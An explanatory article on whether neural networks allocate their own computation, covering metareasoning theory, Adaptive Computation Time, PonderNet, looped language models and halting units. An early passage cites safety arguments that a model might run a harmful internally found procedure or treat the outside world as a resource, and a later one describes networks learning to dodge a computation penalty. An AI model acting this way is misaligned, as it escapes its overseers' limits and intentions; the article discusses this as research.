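# Do neural networks learn to allocate their own computation strategically?

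## What it means for a network to allocate its own computation

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights. Nobody writes its rules by hand. Instead, an automatic training procedure adjusts the weights until the program does well at some task. In the simplest designs, running the network takes the same amount of arithmetic for every input, so an image classifier does as much work on a photograph of a blank wall as on one of a crowd. But some networks do more arithmetic for one input than for another, or use the same amount for different purposes, even though no engineer specified when they should. A language model may write three lines of reasoning about one question and three pages about the next. A game-playing agent may start a puzzle with a few moves that make no progress but give it time to compute.

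A network that allocates its own computation looks from the outside as if it is budgeting. Some process in the network may be weighing the benefit of further computation against the resources it would use, or the behavior may be a reflex that training produced because it worked well on average. The two can look identical for a long time, and telling them apart takes a little decision theory and a way to look inside the network.

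Part of the interest comes from AI safety. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) argued that even a system whose only task is prediction would have to manage its own time and attention to predict well. For example, a model predicting what will appear tomorrow on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, cannot simulate the whole world, so it has to pick out the relevant parts. The paper called such management "probably necessary for all practical competent predictors". It also described two ways this could go wrong. A model that searches internally for a useful procedure might find and run a harmful one, and a model that tries to use its resources efficiently might start to treat the outside world as another resource. The paper based its argument on what the task demands and reported no experiments, so whether any actual network does this remains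 open.

### How a language model computes

Most large language models are transformers, a type of network that processes tokens (words or pieces of words). A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output, and in a language model it produces one token.

The forward pass first turns every token of the text so far into a list of numbers, called the hidden state, which also encodes the token's position. The hidden states then go through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part moves information between positions. For every token, it computes three more lists, a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of the tokens up to that point and takes a mix of their values, weighted towards those whose keys match best. The feedforward part then works on each position separately. Each part computes an update $\delta$ and adds it to the hidden state,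 so that $h$ becomes $h + \delta$, as Merrill and Sabharwal set out in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025). After the last layer, the network converts the hidden state at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The system uses those scores to pick a token and appends it to the text, and the next forward pass starts from the longer text.

Training of a language model usually starts with next-token prediction, which adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability the network gives to the token that actually came next in a passage of existing text. In reinforcement learning, the network produces an output, such as an answer or a series of moves. A scoring rule turns the result into a reward, and training makes whatever led to high reward more likely. Engineers often use reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models, which are language models that write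 out a stretch of thinking of variable length before they answer.

In reinforcement learning, the reward can include a penalty for every token the model writes. Next-token prediction has no such penalty, since every forward pass of a standard transformer uses about the same amount of computation regardless of what the model computes. If prediction creates any pressure to economise, it has to come from the network's limited capacity, because using capacity for one task leaves less for others.

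### What is scarce

Depth is the tightest limit. The number of layers caps how many steps can follow one another within a forward pass. Among the six open models whose specifications appear in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), the shallowest has 40 layers and the deepest 88. Each layer contains several operations in sequence, so Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, counted operations on at most two numbers instead. They measured the longest chain in which each operation needs the result of the one before. Adding a thousand numbers takes about ten steps by this count, because pairs can be added in parallel. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the chain has at most $11{,}322 + 20 \log_2 T$ steps, where $T$ is the length of the text in tokens. This comes to 11,662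 at the maximum length, and doubling the text adds only 20 steps. The network can do many operations in parallel, but a problem that needs a longer chain of dependent steps will not fit into one pass.

For some problems, a few dozen extra layers can greatly increase the size of the input a network can handle. One example is deciding, from a list of links between points, whether two of the points are connected. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that 32 layers are enough for up to 128 points, and 80 layers for up to 2.1 billion. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. In their experiments on a related class of problems, though, the depth that training needed was close to what the theory predicted.

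Width, the length of the hidden state, is also scarce, because everything the network computes at a position must share the same list of numbers, including anything that will only be useful later. The transformers that Merrill and Sabharwal construct in their proofs have to reset used entries to zero, because leftovers from one step would corrupt the next. Extra width is also a poor substitute for depth. On the problems they study, depth need only grow with the logarithm of the input's length, whereas a network of fixed depth would need a width that grows faster than any polynomial in that length.

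A transformer can get around the depth limit by writing tokens. Each token becomes input to the next pass, so a result from the last layer of one pass can enter the first layer of the next. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), a survey, cites a proof by Li and colleagues that a transformer with a constant number of layers can simulate any logical circuit of size $T$ with $T$ tokens of reasoning. The length of the reasoning is therefore a computational resource, and using it takes time and costs money. Moves play the same role for a game-playing agent that runs its network once per move.

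A standard transformer cannot change its number of layers while running, only how it uses them. When the limit is on tokens or moves, a network can also vary how many it uses.

### When more computation is worth its cost

The theory of such decisions is older than language models. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, distinguish the object-level decision about which action to take in the world from the metalevel decision about which computations to run before acting. They trace the idea of choosing computations by their expected benefit to two authors writing in 1968, one of whom, I. J. Good, wanted to control the search of a chess program. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea into a theory called rational metareasoning, in work that culminated in a 1991 book. According to Liu's (1999) summary in *Rational Metareasoning*, the ideal controller in that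 book keeps running whichever computation has the highest value until every available one has a negative value, and then acts.

A meta-level choice, then, is a decision about which computation to perform, or how much. The value of a computation $c$ is the expected value of the best decision after it, minus the value of the best decision now, minus the cost:

$$\text{VOC}(c) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_a U(a \mid \text{after } c)\right] - \max_a U(a \mid \text{now}) - \text{cost}(c)$$

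Here $a$ ranges over the possible actions or answers and $U$ is how good each one looks on the information at hand.

Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly if it answers now. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and each token of reasoning subtracts 0.001. Another 100 tokens would raise the chance to 85%, which adds 0.15 to the expected score and subtracts 0.10, so the model should continue. The 100 tokens after that would raise the chance only to 88%, which adds 0.03 and subtracts 0.10, so it should stop before using them. If the penalty doubles to 0.002 per token, the first 100 tokens add 0.15 and subtract 0.20, so the model should answer immediately. If the value of a right answer also doubles, the original decisions return, because they depend only on the ratio of the penalty per token to the value of a right answer.

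The 0.15 gain comes entirely from cases in which the extra reasoning changes the answer. Suppose that in three cases out of four the reasoning confirms the first answer, which then has a 90% chance of being right. In the remaining case it leads to a different answer with a 70% chance of being right, while the first answer's chance drops to 10%. Overall, the model is right $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.7 = 85\%$ of the time. If it always kept its first answer, it would be right $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 70\%$ of the time, the same as before the extra reasoning. Reasoning that could only confirm the first answer therefore has no value, however much confidence it adds.

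The decision to stop at 85% considered only the next 100 tokens. Suppose instead that the first 100 tokens raise the chance from 70% to 72% and the next 100 raise it to 95%. The first block fails the test on its own because it gains 0.02 at a cost of 0.10, but the two blocks together gain 0.25 at a cost of 0.20. Hay and colleagues write that this one-step test "has a tendency to stop too early", and they proved that whenever it favours computing, so does the optimal policy. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) addresses the problem by defining the value of a computation to include the benefits and costs of continuing optimally afterwards.

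Even with the shortcut, the theory has worked in practice. *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013, dating from about 1990) describes an Othello program that estimates the value of examining each further position and skips those that could not change its move. It played against alpha-beta search, the standard method, which explores move sequences to a fixed depth, in this case six moves. Russell's program won six games to two and examined 76,371 positions, compared with 4.6 million for alpha-beta. Eight games is a small sample, but luck is unlikely to explain a sixtyfold saving.

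Researchers now apply the same rule to reasoning models. In *CODA* (2026), the ideal policy generates tokens until the marginal gain in accuracy no longer justifies the added computation. *MetaCtrl* (2026) treats overthinking, or reasoning past the point where it improves the answer, as a failure to follow such a rule. The rule sets a standard for how a model should use its tokens, but meeting that standard doesn't show that the model weighed the gain in accuracy against the added computation.

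### A designer's rule, a habit and a choice

In many systems, a rule set by the designer decides how much computation to allow, and the network has no part in that decision. For example, the rule may give every token 80 layers, or every answer at most 4,000 tokens of reasoning.

A learned allocation habit is a rule for allocating computation that training fixed in the weights and that the network applies without comparing the benefit of more computation with the amount used. *Learning When to Think* (Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet, 2026) describes a model that may well have one. It is a reasoning model, trained with reinforcement learning, whose first token selects almost no thinking, short thinking or long thinking. The reward made each mode worthwhile at a different length of response. Mean length fell from 4,796 tokens to 2,811, with the largest reductions on easier problems. This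 behaviour is useful and adaptive, but the trade-off between length and accuracy was in the reward, which is absent after training. The finished model may simply associate certain kinds of question with certain first tokens.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) argues that whether a system is an optimiser depends on the algorithm it runs internally, and that good results alone do not make it one. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in the bottle well because a person designed it to, but the cap itself optimises nothing.

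To choose its computations as it runs, a network would need to estimate, in some form, their benefits and the resources they use, and these estimates would together have to determine how the computation proceeds. Training can produce such a procedure, so an allocation can be both learned and chosen. Callaway and colleagues built a program that works this way, though it is not a neural network. Before each step, it scores every available computation by taking a weighted sum of estimated benefits and subtracting a weighted penalty for computing. It stops when no score is positive. Training sets the weights, but the program recalculates the scores at each step. On a task of deciding when to stop gathering evidence for a yes-or-no forecast, it came within 5.2% of the best possible performance at every penalty tested.

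A choice is often no better than a habit, because weighing computations itself takes computation. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, point out that deciding what to compute is often harder than the original problem. They propose judging an agent by whether its whole program is the best one its hardware could run in its environment, which they call bounded optimality. The best program may do no weighing at all. If the stakes and the computation each option requires never change, a good habit gets the same results as a choice with less computation. A choice has the advantage when conditions shift in ways that training did not cover, so a difference between the two should show up under such shifts.

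### Four criteria

Claims that a network allocates its computation vary in strength, depending on which of four criteria they include: variation, fit, internal cause and response to compute penalties. Each criterion rules out an explanation that the earlier ones do not.

Variation requires only that a network use computation differently on different inputs. This is easy to establish but shows little, because a model meets the requirement even if the length of its output varies at random or simply increases with the length of the prompt.

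Fit requires the amount of computation to vary with the gain from further computation, which excludes the rambler. This gain is different from difficulty, since a hopeless problem is extremely difficult but, by the rule above, should get no computation. Even a close fit can be a by-product of the method a model follows. Long multiplication takes more lines for ten-digit numbers than for two-digit ones, so a model that writes out the method will produce more tokens for the longer problem even if nothing in the model regulates length.

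The internal cause criterion is meant to rule out by-products. To meet it, researchers must identify a state inside the network that sets how much computation it uses or how it uses it, then show that changing this state while keeping the input the same changes the computation. The state could still be tied to a long response by a fixed link, which would be a habit with a known mechanism.

Price response requires the allocation to change correctly, without retraining, when the price or benefit of computation changes. In the worked example, a model that reasons for 100 tokens at the lower price should answer immediately at the higher price. It should return to 100 tokens if the stakes double along with the price. This second test would catch a model that merely writes less whenever the word "expensive" appears. Reasoning models may respond poorly to such changes. *When Should an In-Context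 Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) cites a finding by Fan and colleagues that these models respond only weakly to point values when they divide a shared token budget.

Price response is the most demanding criterion, but it does not replace internal cause. Researchers can test price response by varying the price and counting tokens, without looking inside the network, and a model that saw many prices in training could have memorized a suitable response length for each. The case for a choice is therefore strongest when a network meets all four criteria and is tested at prices well outside the training range.

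### Probes, patching and steering

To establish an internal cause, researchers first need to find a candidate state, usually with a probe. A probe is a simple model, often a weighted sum, that they train to predict a piece of information from a network's hidden states. They might record the hidden states for a few thousand questions of known difficulty, fit the probe on some and test it on the rest. If the probe predicts difficulty well, the hidden states contain information about difficulty, but the network may not use it.

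Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information in a hidden state. Researchers run the network on two inputs, say an easy question and a hard one, and save a hidden state from the hard run. They then rerun the easy question, replace the hidden state at the same layer and position with the saved one, and let the computation continue. If the network now reasons at length about the easy question, the saved state carried something that sets how long the network reasons. If nothing changes, the state may be irrelevant, or another part of the network may hold a copy of the same information.

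In steering, researchers add a chosen direction to the hidden state. The direction is a list of numbers of the same length as the hidden state, often the average difference between the states recorded on two kinds of input. Researchers can vary the size of the addition and see whether the behaviour changes with it. The method is easy to apply, but its results are also easy to overinterpret. A large enough addition moves the hidden state outside the range the network normally produces, where the output may change for reasons unrelated to how the network normally works. A direction that lengthens reasoning might also only make the token that ends reasoning less likely, without changing any estimate of whether more reasoning would help. Comparison with a random direction of the same size helps with the first problem but not the second.

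## Networks with a built-in halting unit

The most direct way to let a network vary its computation is to take one that can apply the same layers repeatedly and add a halting unit, a small trained part that uses the hidden state after each step to determine whether the network takes another. Much of what internally controls the amount of computation is therefore known in advance, because the designers connected the unit's output to it. But they don't specify what the output should depend on. Training could make it depend on how much another step would improve the result, or on something that usually accompanies that improvement, such as the length of the input.

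### Adaptive Computation Time

*Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) introduced the design that later halting units build on. Recurrent networks read a sequence one item at a time and carry a hidden state from each item to the next. An ordinary recurrent network updates this state once per item, but one with Adaptive Computation Time (ACT) can update it several times before moving to the next item.

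After step $n$, the halting unit computes a score $h_n$ between 0 and 1 from the hidden state. The network adds up the scores and stops at the first step $N$ at which the total reaches $1 - \varepsilon$:

$$N = \min\{n : h_1 + \dots + h_n \ge 1 - \varepsilon\}, \qquad R = 1 - (h_1 + \dots + h_{N-1})$$

Graves set $\varepsilon$ to 0.01. A score can approach 1 but never equal it, so without this allowance every item would take at least two steps. The remainder $R$ is 1 minus the sum of the earlier scores, and it replaces the score of the last step.

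Suppose the scores are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4. The running totals are 0.3, 0.8 and 1.2, so the network stops after three steps, with a remainder of $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$. It averages the outputs of the three steps with weights 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and does the same with the hidden states. If the outputs were 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, the network would produce $0.12 + 0.35 + 0.18 = 0.65$. The last output has a weight of only 0.2, even though it draws on all the computation. Graves accepted this because an average changes smoothly when the scores change, so the usual training procedure can adjust the scores gradually.

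If steps were free, training would push the network to take as many as possible, since more steps mean fewer errors. Graves therefore added a charge, the ponder cost, to the prediction loss $L$:

$$\hat{L} = L + \tau \sum_t (N_t + R_t)$$

Here $t$ runs over the items of the sequence and $\tau$ sets how heavily computation is penalized. The item in the example adds $3.2\tau$. Because $N$ is a whole number, training cannot lower it by small adjustments, so it holds $N$ constant and reduces $R$ instead. $R$ falls only if the earlier scores rise, and once the first two add up to 0.99, the network no longer takes the third step.

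An alternative is to treat the weights as probabilities and penalize the expected number of steps. Graves tried this and found that the networks learned to avoid most of the penalty. They output a first score just below the threshold, then scores of zero for many steps, then one high enough to stop. Nearly all the weight fell on the first step, so the penalty was for about one step even though the networks used many. The last step had a tiny weight, but the networks gave it a state with such large values that it still dominated the average.

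With the penalty on $N + R$, the method worked well on artificial problems. In one, parity, the network sees a list of 64 numbers and must say whether the count of ones is odd. Without ACT, the average error was almost 40%, against 50% for guessing. With ACT and a penalty of 0.03 or less, it was below 5%, and in the more successful networks the number of steps grew roughly in line with the number of digits to count. On adding numbers, the most efficient networks took close to one extra step per extra digit, as in long addition by hand. The number of steps matched difficulty less well on a task that chained logical operations, where some networks took more than ten steps for a single operation, the easiest case.

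The time penalty $\tau$ shapes the halting unit only through the training loss. A trained network does not receive $\tau$ as an input, so getting different behaviour at a different penalty requires training another network. Graves trained 20 networks at each of a range of penalties and reported that the behaviour was "quite sensitive" to the value. ACT therefore does not respond to the penalty in the sense of the fourth criterion.

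### Pauses in text and random strings

Graves also trained a network to predict Wikipedia text one character at a time, including the markup. ACT made little difference to accuracy, and the network took far fewer steps per character than on the artificial problems. But it consistently took extra steps at the spaces between words, and even more at commas and full stops.

This pattern does not simply follow how hard the next character is to predict. The character after a full stop is almost always a space, which is trivial to predict. Graves suggested that the network used the extra steps to prepare for the next word or sentence, but this remained speculation because no experiment tested what those steps computed.

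Random strings are a clearer test of whether the halting unit responds to difficulty or to the benefit of more computation. Nothing in the preceding text determines the digits of an ID number, so the prediction error is high and no amount of computation can lower it. The unit would use many steps on these digits only if it responded to difficulty. In the passage that Graves plotted, which contained two ID numbers, the error rose on them but the number of steps didn't. Graves did not report that the network computed less there than on ordinary text.

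This is what the second criterion, fit, requires, but the evidence is two strings in one plot. The unit may instead have learned to give digits few steps, whatever the digits are. A comparison with digits that follow a computable rule, such as the answers to sums, would test this.

### PonderNet

Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, changed what the halting unit's output means. In ACT, the scores are shares of a total. In PonderNet, the output $\lambda_n$ is the probability of stopping at step $n$ given that the network has not stopped before. The probability of stopping at exactly step $n$ is then

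$$p_n = \lambda_n (1-\lambda_1)(1-\lambda_2)\cdots(1-\lambda_{n-1})$$

If the halting unit outputs 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 at the first three steps, the network stops at the first step with probability 0.2. It reaches the second step with probability 0.8 and stops there half the time, which gives 0.4. It reaches the third with probability 0.4 and stops there with probability $0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.36$. That leaves 0.04 for later steps. If three steps are the maximum, the third step also gets this 0.04, for a total of 0.40.

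When the trained network runs, it draws at random with probability $\lambda_n$ after each step and returns the output of the step at which it stops. There is no averaging of outputs. The training loss is an average instead, in which each step's prediction $\hat{y}_n$ gets its own score against the right answer $y$:

$$L = \sum_n p_n\, \ell(y, \hat{y}_n) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_G)$$

The second term replaces the ponder cost. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_n p_n \log (p_n / p_G(n))$, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The reference distribution $p_G$ describes when a network would stop if it had a fixed probability $\lambda_p$ of stopping after every step, which takes $1/\lambda_p$ steps on average. For $\lambda_p = 0.5$ and a maximum of three steps, the reference is 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the distribution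 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 from the example has a penalty of about $0.19\beta$.

The penalty is for departing from a typical number of steps, not for computing, so a network that always stopped immediately would also incur it. Banino and colleagues intended this, because the penalty keeps some probability on every number of steps, so training covers them all. It also made the method less sensitive to its settings than ACT. On parity, networks trained with a reference length of ten steps still took about three. The only setting that failed was $\lambda_p = 0.9$, which corresponds to roughly one step.

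PonderNet solved parity more accurately than ACT and in fewer steps. In a harder version, the researchers trained both networks on lists with 1 to 48 digits to count and tested them on lists with 49 to 96. PonderNet was almost perfectly accurate and increased its steps to about five, nearly twice as many as before, while ACT did no better than chance. On bAbI, a set of 20 kinds of simple question about short stories, a transformer with PonderNet solved all 20 using 1,658 steps. Banino and colleagues report that an earlier transformer with ACT used 10,161.

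The parity result is the best evidence in this early work that a halting unit can generalize beyond the problem sizes it trained on. On problems longer than those in training, the network took more steps and got the right answers.

### A test with known difficulty

Nobody knows how much computation a given token of ordinary text requires, so when a halting unit uses more on some tokens, it is hard to tell whether the extra computation was necessary. Moosa, Lohit and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers* by training small models on problems whose difficulty they could set.

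ANIRA is a transformer with three parts: a first layer that reads the input, a middle block that runs up to $D$ times, and a last layer that turns the result into a prediction. The number of runs can differ between tokens, and a token that stops early keeps its hidden state fixed so that other tokens can still attend to it.

The researchers built two versions, which differ in when they decide how many times to run the middle block. The early version decides before the first run. A small network reads the token's hidden state and outputs a probability for each number of runs from 1 to $D$, and the trained model uses the most probable number. The online version has a halting unit that works like PonderNet's, with an output after every run. The trained model stops once the accumulated halting probability reaches 0.5, so outputs of 0.2 and 0.5 would stop it after the second run. Only the online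 version can use what the middle block has worked out so far, and the early version's decision network is too small to work it out independently. In both versions, the part that makes the decision holds about 8% of the parameters.

Both train on the same objective, $L = L_{\text{CE}} + \gamma L_{\text{C}}$. The first term is the prediction loss on the answer tokens. The second is the average, over question and answer tokens alike, of the divergence between the token's distribution $q$ over numbers of runs and a reference $p(d) \propto b^{-d}$, which makes each further run less likely by a factor of $b$. This divergence splits into parts:

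$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = -H(q) + (\log b)\, \mathbb{E}_q[d] + \text{constant}$$

$H(q)$ is the entropy of $q$, a measure of how spread out it is, so the first part discourages the model from putting all the probability on one depth early in training. The second part penalizes computation directly, by a fixed amount for each expected run. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and $b = 2$, the values for one of the tasks, the penalty for each run is about 0.07 per token. The objective does not indicate which problems are hard.

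The tasks included MANO, in which the model evaluates arithmetic expressions with 3 to 16 operations and gives the remainder after division by 23. In BREVO, the model sees up to 30 points joined by arrows showing dependencies, and has to list, in order, everything a chosen point depends on. CLRS-Text covers standard algorithms such as sorting and finding shortest paths. The researchers also used strings from an artificial grammar and measured each token's difficulty by how much work a parsing program did on it.

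The models used more computation on harder inputs in all of these tasks. They used more runs for expressions with more operations and for larger sets of points, and reached 94.3% accuracy on MANO and 100% on BREVO. On the artificial grammar, the rank correlation between a token's depth and the number of multiplications in the parser was 0.65 for the early version and 0.49 for the online one. The models varied their depth across tokens on this task even though the researchers had set $b = 1$, which makes the penalty for a run zero.

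The allocation developed in two phases. At first, both versions rapidly increased their computation, often to nearly the maximum, while accuracy rose, on easy problems first and hard ones later. Then computation fell and accuracy held. One would expect this from the objective. While the model makes many errors, an extra run can lower the prediction loss by more than the penalty for that run. Once errors are rare, the penalty is most of the loss that training can still reduce. This tradeoff happens in the training procedure, over tens of thousands of steps.

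### What early and online decisions depend on

On MANO and BREVO, the online version reached the same accuracy with fewer runs. To find out why, Moosa and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts the depth of each answer token in BREVO from four features of the problem. One feature, the number of other points in the answer that directly depend on the one being listed, describes the drawing of points and arrows. The other three describe how far an algorithm for the task has progressed when it reaches that token: the depth of the search, the number of points ready to be listed, and the number that become ready once this one is listed.

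| Feature of the answer token | Early: coefficient | Early: variance explained | Online: coefficient | Online: variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points that directly depend on it | +0.134 | 3.51% | +0.168 | 2.85% |
| Depth of the search | −0.005 | under 0.5% | +0.302 | 5.12% |
| Points ready for listing | +0.047 | 0.55% | +0.171 | 3.60% |
| Points it makes ready | −0.079 | 0.46% | −0.286 | 3.72% |

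Each percentage is the share of the variation in depth that the regression no longer explains when the feature is removed, with the total number of points held constant. In the early version, only the structural feature matters much. In a simpler regression, the total number of points explains 28% of the variation in the early version and 5% in the online version. The early version seems to estimate difficulty from the size and shape of the problem. The online version's depth rises by about 0.3 runs for each further level of the search, and falls when listing a point makes others ready.

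The online version also uses the structural feature, with a slightly larger coefficient, so it relies on the state of the algorithm in addition to the surface cues. However, the regression shows only correlations. The halting unit controls the depth, but the researchers did not alter a representation of search depth inside the hidden state to see whether the unit responded to it.

Early decisions can also reflect the structure of a problem. In MANO the operator comes before its two operands, so "add 3 and 4" appears as "+ 3 4". The early version allocates the most runs to operators that come just after the first operand of a larger expression is complete, and the number of runs increases with the size of that operand. The operand's value can be computed at that point, so the model appears to be solving the problem as it reads. The text so far contains all the information this requires, which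 may be why a decision before the first run is good enough.

### More computation without better answers

On CLRS-Text, the models allocated more computation to larger inputs, but they do not seem to have learned a general procedure that they run for longer. Their accuracy dropped sharply at input sizes missing from the training set, even sizes between two that they had trained on. On MANO, accuracy collapsed on problems with more than 16 operations, the most in the training set. The online version held up somewhat better than the early one, but a transformer that repeats its layers a fixed number of times and an ordinary one without repeated layers also failed, so the halting mechanism did not cause the failure.

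The halting units used more runs on bigger inputs even at unfamiliar sizes, where the extra runs achieved little. This matters more to the question of strategic allocation than the failure alone. A unit that estimated the gain from further runs would have to detect how little they achieved. These units behave more as if they had learned to associate bigger inputs with more runs. PonderNet's success on longer parity problems shows that extra steps can help outside the training range, though parity is far simpler than most tasks in CLRS-Text.

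Moosa and colleagues also tried natural language. They took a Llama model that other researchers had converted to run a block of layers eight times, added each kind of decision, and trained it further on about 5 billion tokens of mathematical text. They tested it on GSM-Symbolic, which consists of school mathematics questions made from templates. It has a main set and two harder sets, which add one and two clauses to each question.

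| Question set | Eight runs: accuracy | Early: accuracy | Early: mean runs | Online: accuracy | Online: mean runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 46.26% | 45.70% | 6.06 | 43.68% | 4.11 |
| One more clause | 23.54% | 24.06% | 6.00 | 23.02% | 4.11 |
| Two more clauses | 5.80% | 5.80% | 5.98 | 5.08% | 4.00 |

Harder questions got no more depth than easier ones and, if anything, got slightly less. The researchers concluded that depth on natural language does not follow any simple notion of difficulty.

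The halting unit may still be allocating computation well, because on the hardest set the model with eight runs was no more accurate than the one that averaged six. Compared with the online version, running all eight times gained 2.6 points on the main set and only 0.7 on the hardest. The models were trained separately, so these differences are a rough guide, but they suggest that the hard questions were mostly beyond the model at any available depth. If so, a halting unit that allocated runs by how much they improved accuracy would not give these questions more. The means are also per token, and a longer solution uses more computation in total even if every token gets the same depth.

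### Looped language models

Researchers have since applied the same idea to larger systems. A looped language model is a transformer that sends each token through the same stack of layers several times, which adds depth without adding weights. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two such models, called Ouro, on 7.7 trillion tokens. The models have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, and with four loops they matched ordinary transformers of 4 and 8 billion parameters on most benchmarks.

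Ouro has a halting unit that defines its probabilities in the same way as PonderNet. Zhu and colleagues explain that if training only minimises the prediction loss, all the probability ends up on the last loop. Later loops usually predict better, so the unit shifts probability towards them. The loss then gives those loops more weight, so training improves them further and the shift continues. To prevent this, the researchers added a reward for entropy, which keeps the probabilities spread out. The reward favours no particular depth, so training at this stage doesn't penalise extra loops.

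The price comes in a second stage, which freezes the language model and trains only the halting unit. For each token, the procedure measures how much the latest loop lowered the prediction loss $\ell$ and converts the improvement into a target probability of continuing:

$$I_t = \max(0,\ \ell_{t-1} - \ell_t), \qquad w_t = \sigma\big(50\,(I_t - 0.005)\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. An improvement of 0.05 gives a target of 0.90 and an improvement of 0.005 gives 0.5, so 0.005 acts as the threshold for whether a loop is worth running. The correct token isn't available when the finished model runs, so the improvement can't be computed, and the halting unit has to estimate from the hidden state whether computation is still helping. Among the designs here, this comes closest to an internal estimate of the value of computation.

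The target still differs from the value of computation. It depends on what the last loop achieved, whereas the value of computation concerns the next one. It also considers one loop at a time, like the one-step test that Hay and colleagues found tends to stop too early. With these constants, the target never falls below 0.44, so even a loop that achieved nothing gets a label close to even odds. As in ACT, the trade-off between accuracy and computation is fixed in the weights. Operators can make the model stop sooner or later by changing the accumulated probability at which it exits, but then the operators are choosing the trade-off.

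The second stage improved the allocation. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the model scored 66% when the halting unit stopped it after an average of 2.5 loops, compared with about 64% before that stage and 67.35% with all four loops. A much simpler rule, which stops when the hidden state barely changes from one loop to the next, scored within one or two points of the trained unit at moderate depths.

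### Trained halting units and simple rules

In *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) compared the trained halting unit with rules that need no training, such as stopping when the model is confident in its prediction or when successive loops agree. Across six benchmarks and both Ouro models, the best such rule was more accurate than the trained unit in five of twelve cases and used fewer loops in seven. It did both in three. Many of the differences were small, so neither method appears clearly better.

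On MANO, where Popescu and colleagues could train their own models, simple stopping rules clearly outperformed learned halting units. A model trained with a fixed weight on each loop's loss and then stopped by a confidence rule needed 1.4 loops on average to reach 95% accuracy, while models trained jointly with a halting unit needed 2.8 or more. The researchers then froze both kinds of model and fitted new halting units to them. The new units did well on the models trained with fixed loss weights, but no better than the old units on the jointly trained ones. Halting units could therefore learn when to stop. The poor results came from joint training, in which the halting probabilities also determine how much each loop learns, and this left the intermediate states less useful.

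These results weaken the idea that a halting unit contains a special estimate of how much further computation would help. The model's predictions already contain much of the information about when to stop, and a fixed confidence threshold can extract it.

### Predicted and actual savings

The average number of steps a halting unit predicts can differ greatly from the number the model runs. In *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, Wu, Heo and Tan (2026) trained looped models of up to 1.3 billion parameters with a maximum of eight loops. They trained most of the halting units, as in ACT, on a weighted mixture of the states from different loops. The units predicted an average of fewer than four loops per token, but the models ran 7.6 to 7.9 loops per token under the standard rule, which stops once the accumulated halting probability reaches 90%.

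The gap arises because the rule depends on a percentile rather than the average. Wu and colleagues give the example of a token with 33% of its probability on the first loop and 18% on the eighth and last. Its average is 3.7 loops, but its cumulative probability cannot reach 90% before the eighth. Stopping sooner makes the predictions worse because training scored only the mixture, never a single loop's state. When the researchers made these models predict from the final state alone, the loss rose by about 0.2 bits per byte of text, which is most of the difference in loss between their smallest and largest models.

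Scoring every loop separately, as PonderNet does, solved this, but only with a strong penalty that favours early stopping. The resulting models ran about three loops per token and had a lower loss than a model with no halting unit that ran the same number of loops. To find out how much of that advantage came from giving the right tokens more loops, Wu and colleagues took the loop counts a model had chosen and randomly reassigned them among its tokens. The loss rose from 1.2202 to 1.2285 bits per byte, which removed about two-fifths of the advantage. Since total computation stayed the same, the rise shows that the model's allocation carried information about which tokens benefit from more loops.

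The benefit is small because there was little to gain from running more loops. A model trained to run exactly three loops was only about 0.02 bits per byte worse than one trained to run eight, and the models with halting units did not beat it. If further loops barely improve predictions on most text, even a perfect choice of when to stop cannot improve them much.

### Whether halting has survived at scale

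Learned halting works in language models with billions of parameters, but it reduces computation only modestly. In *AdaPonderLM*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters that run the whole transformer repeatedly and stop separately for each token. A model with 1.4 billion parameters matched the loss of its fixed-depth counterpart while using 3.7 times the computation of a single pass instead of 4 times.

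The size of that saving depends largely on a setting the designers chose. The training penalty applies only to the lowest tenth of the halting unit's outputs and pushes them towards the level at which the token stops, so the designers set roughly how much computation to cut, and training determined where. Song and colleagues found that this worked better than cutting the same amount by a fixed rule, and that tokens with high prediction loss got more steps. However, high loss is a measure of difficulty, and some difficult tokens, such as those in a random ID number, can't be predicted better with more steps.

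Servers generate many texts at once, and each joint step has to wait for the token that needs the most loops, which further reduces the savings from halting early. At a setting that preserved the quality of the larger Ouro model, Wu and colleagues found that individual tokens skipped about a tenth of the loops, while a batch of 32 skipped about one percent. According to *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026), Ouro's released code runs every loop and uses the halting unit only to select which loop's state produces the output.

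Variable depth also complicates training. Zhu and colleagues began with eight loops and cut them to four after the loss became unstable. They also tried reinforcement learning, but it brought no significant improvement. They attributed this mainly to the halting mechanism, because the standard software for fast text generation assumes a fixed sequence of operations. When they instead trained with all four loops on every token, the model still used fewer at run time where that helped, and they could not explain why.

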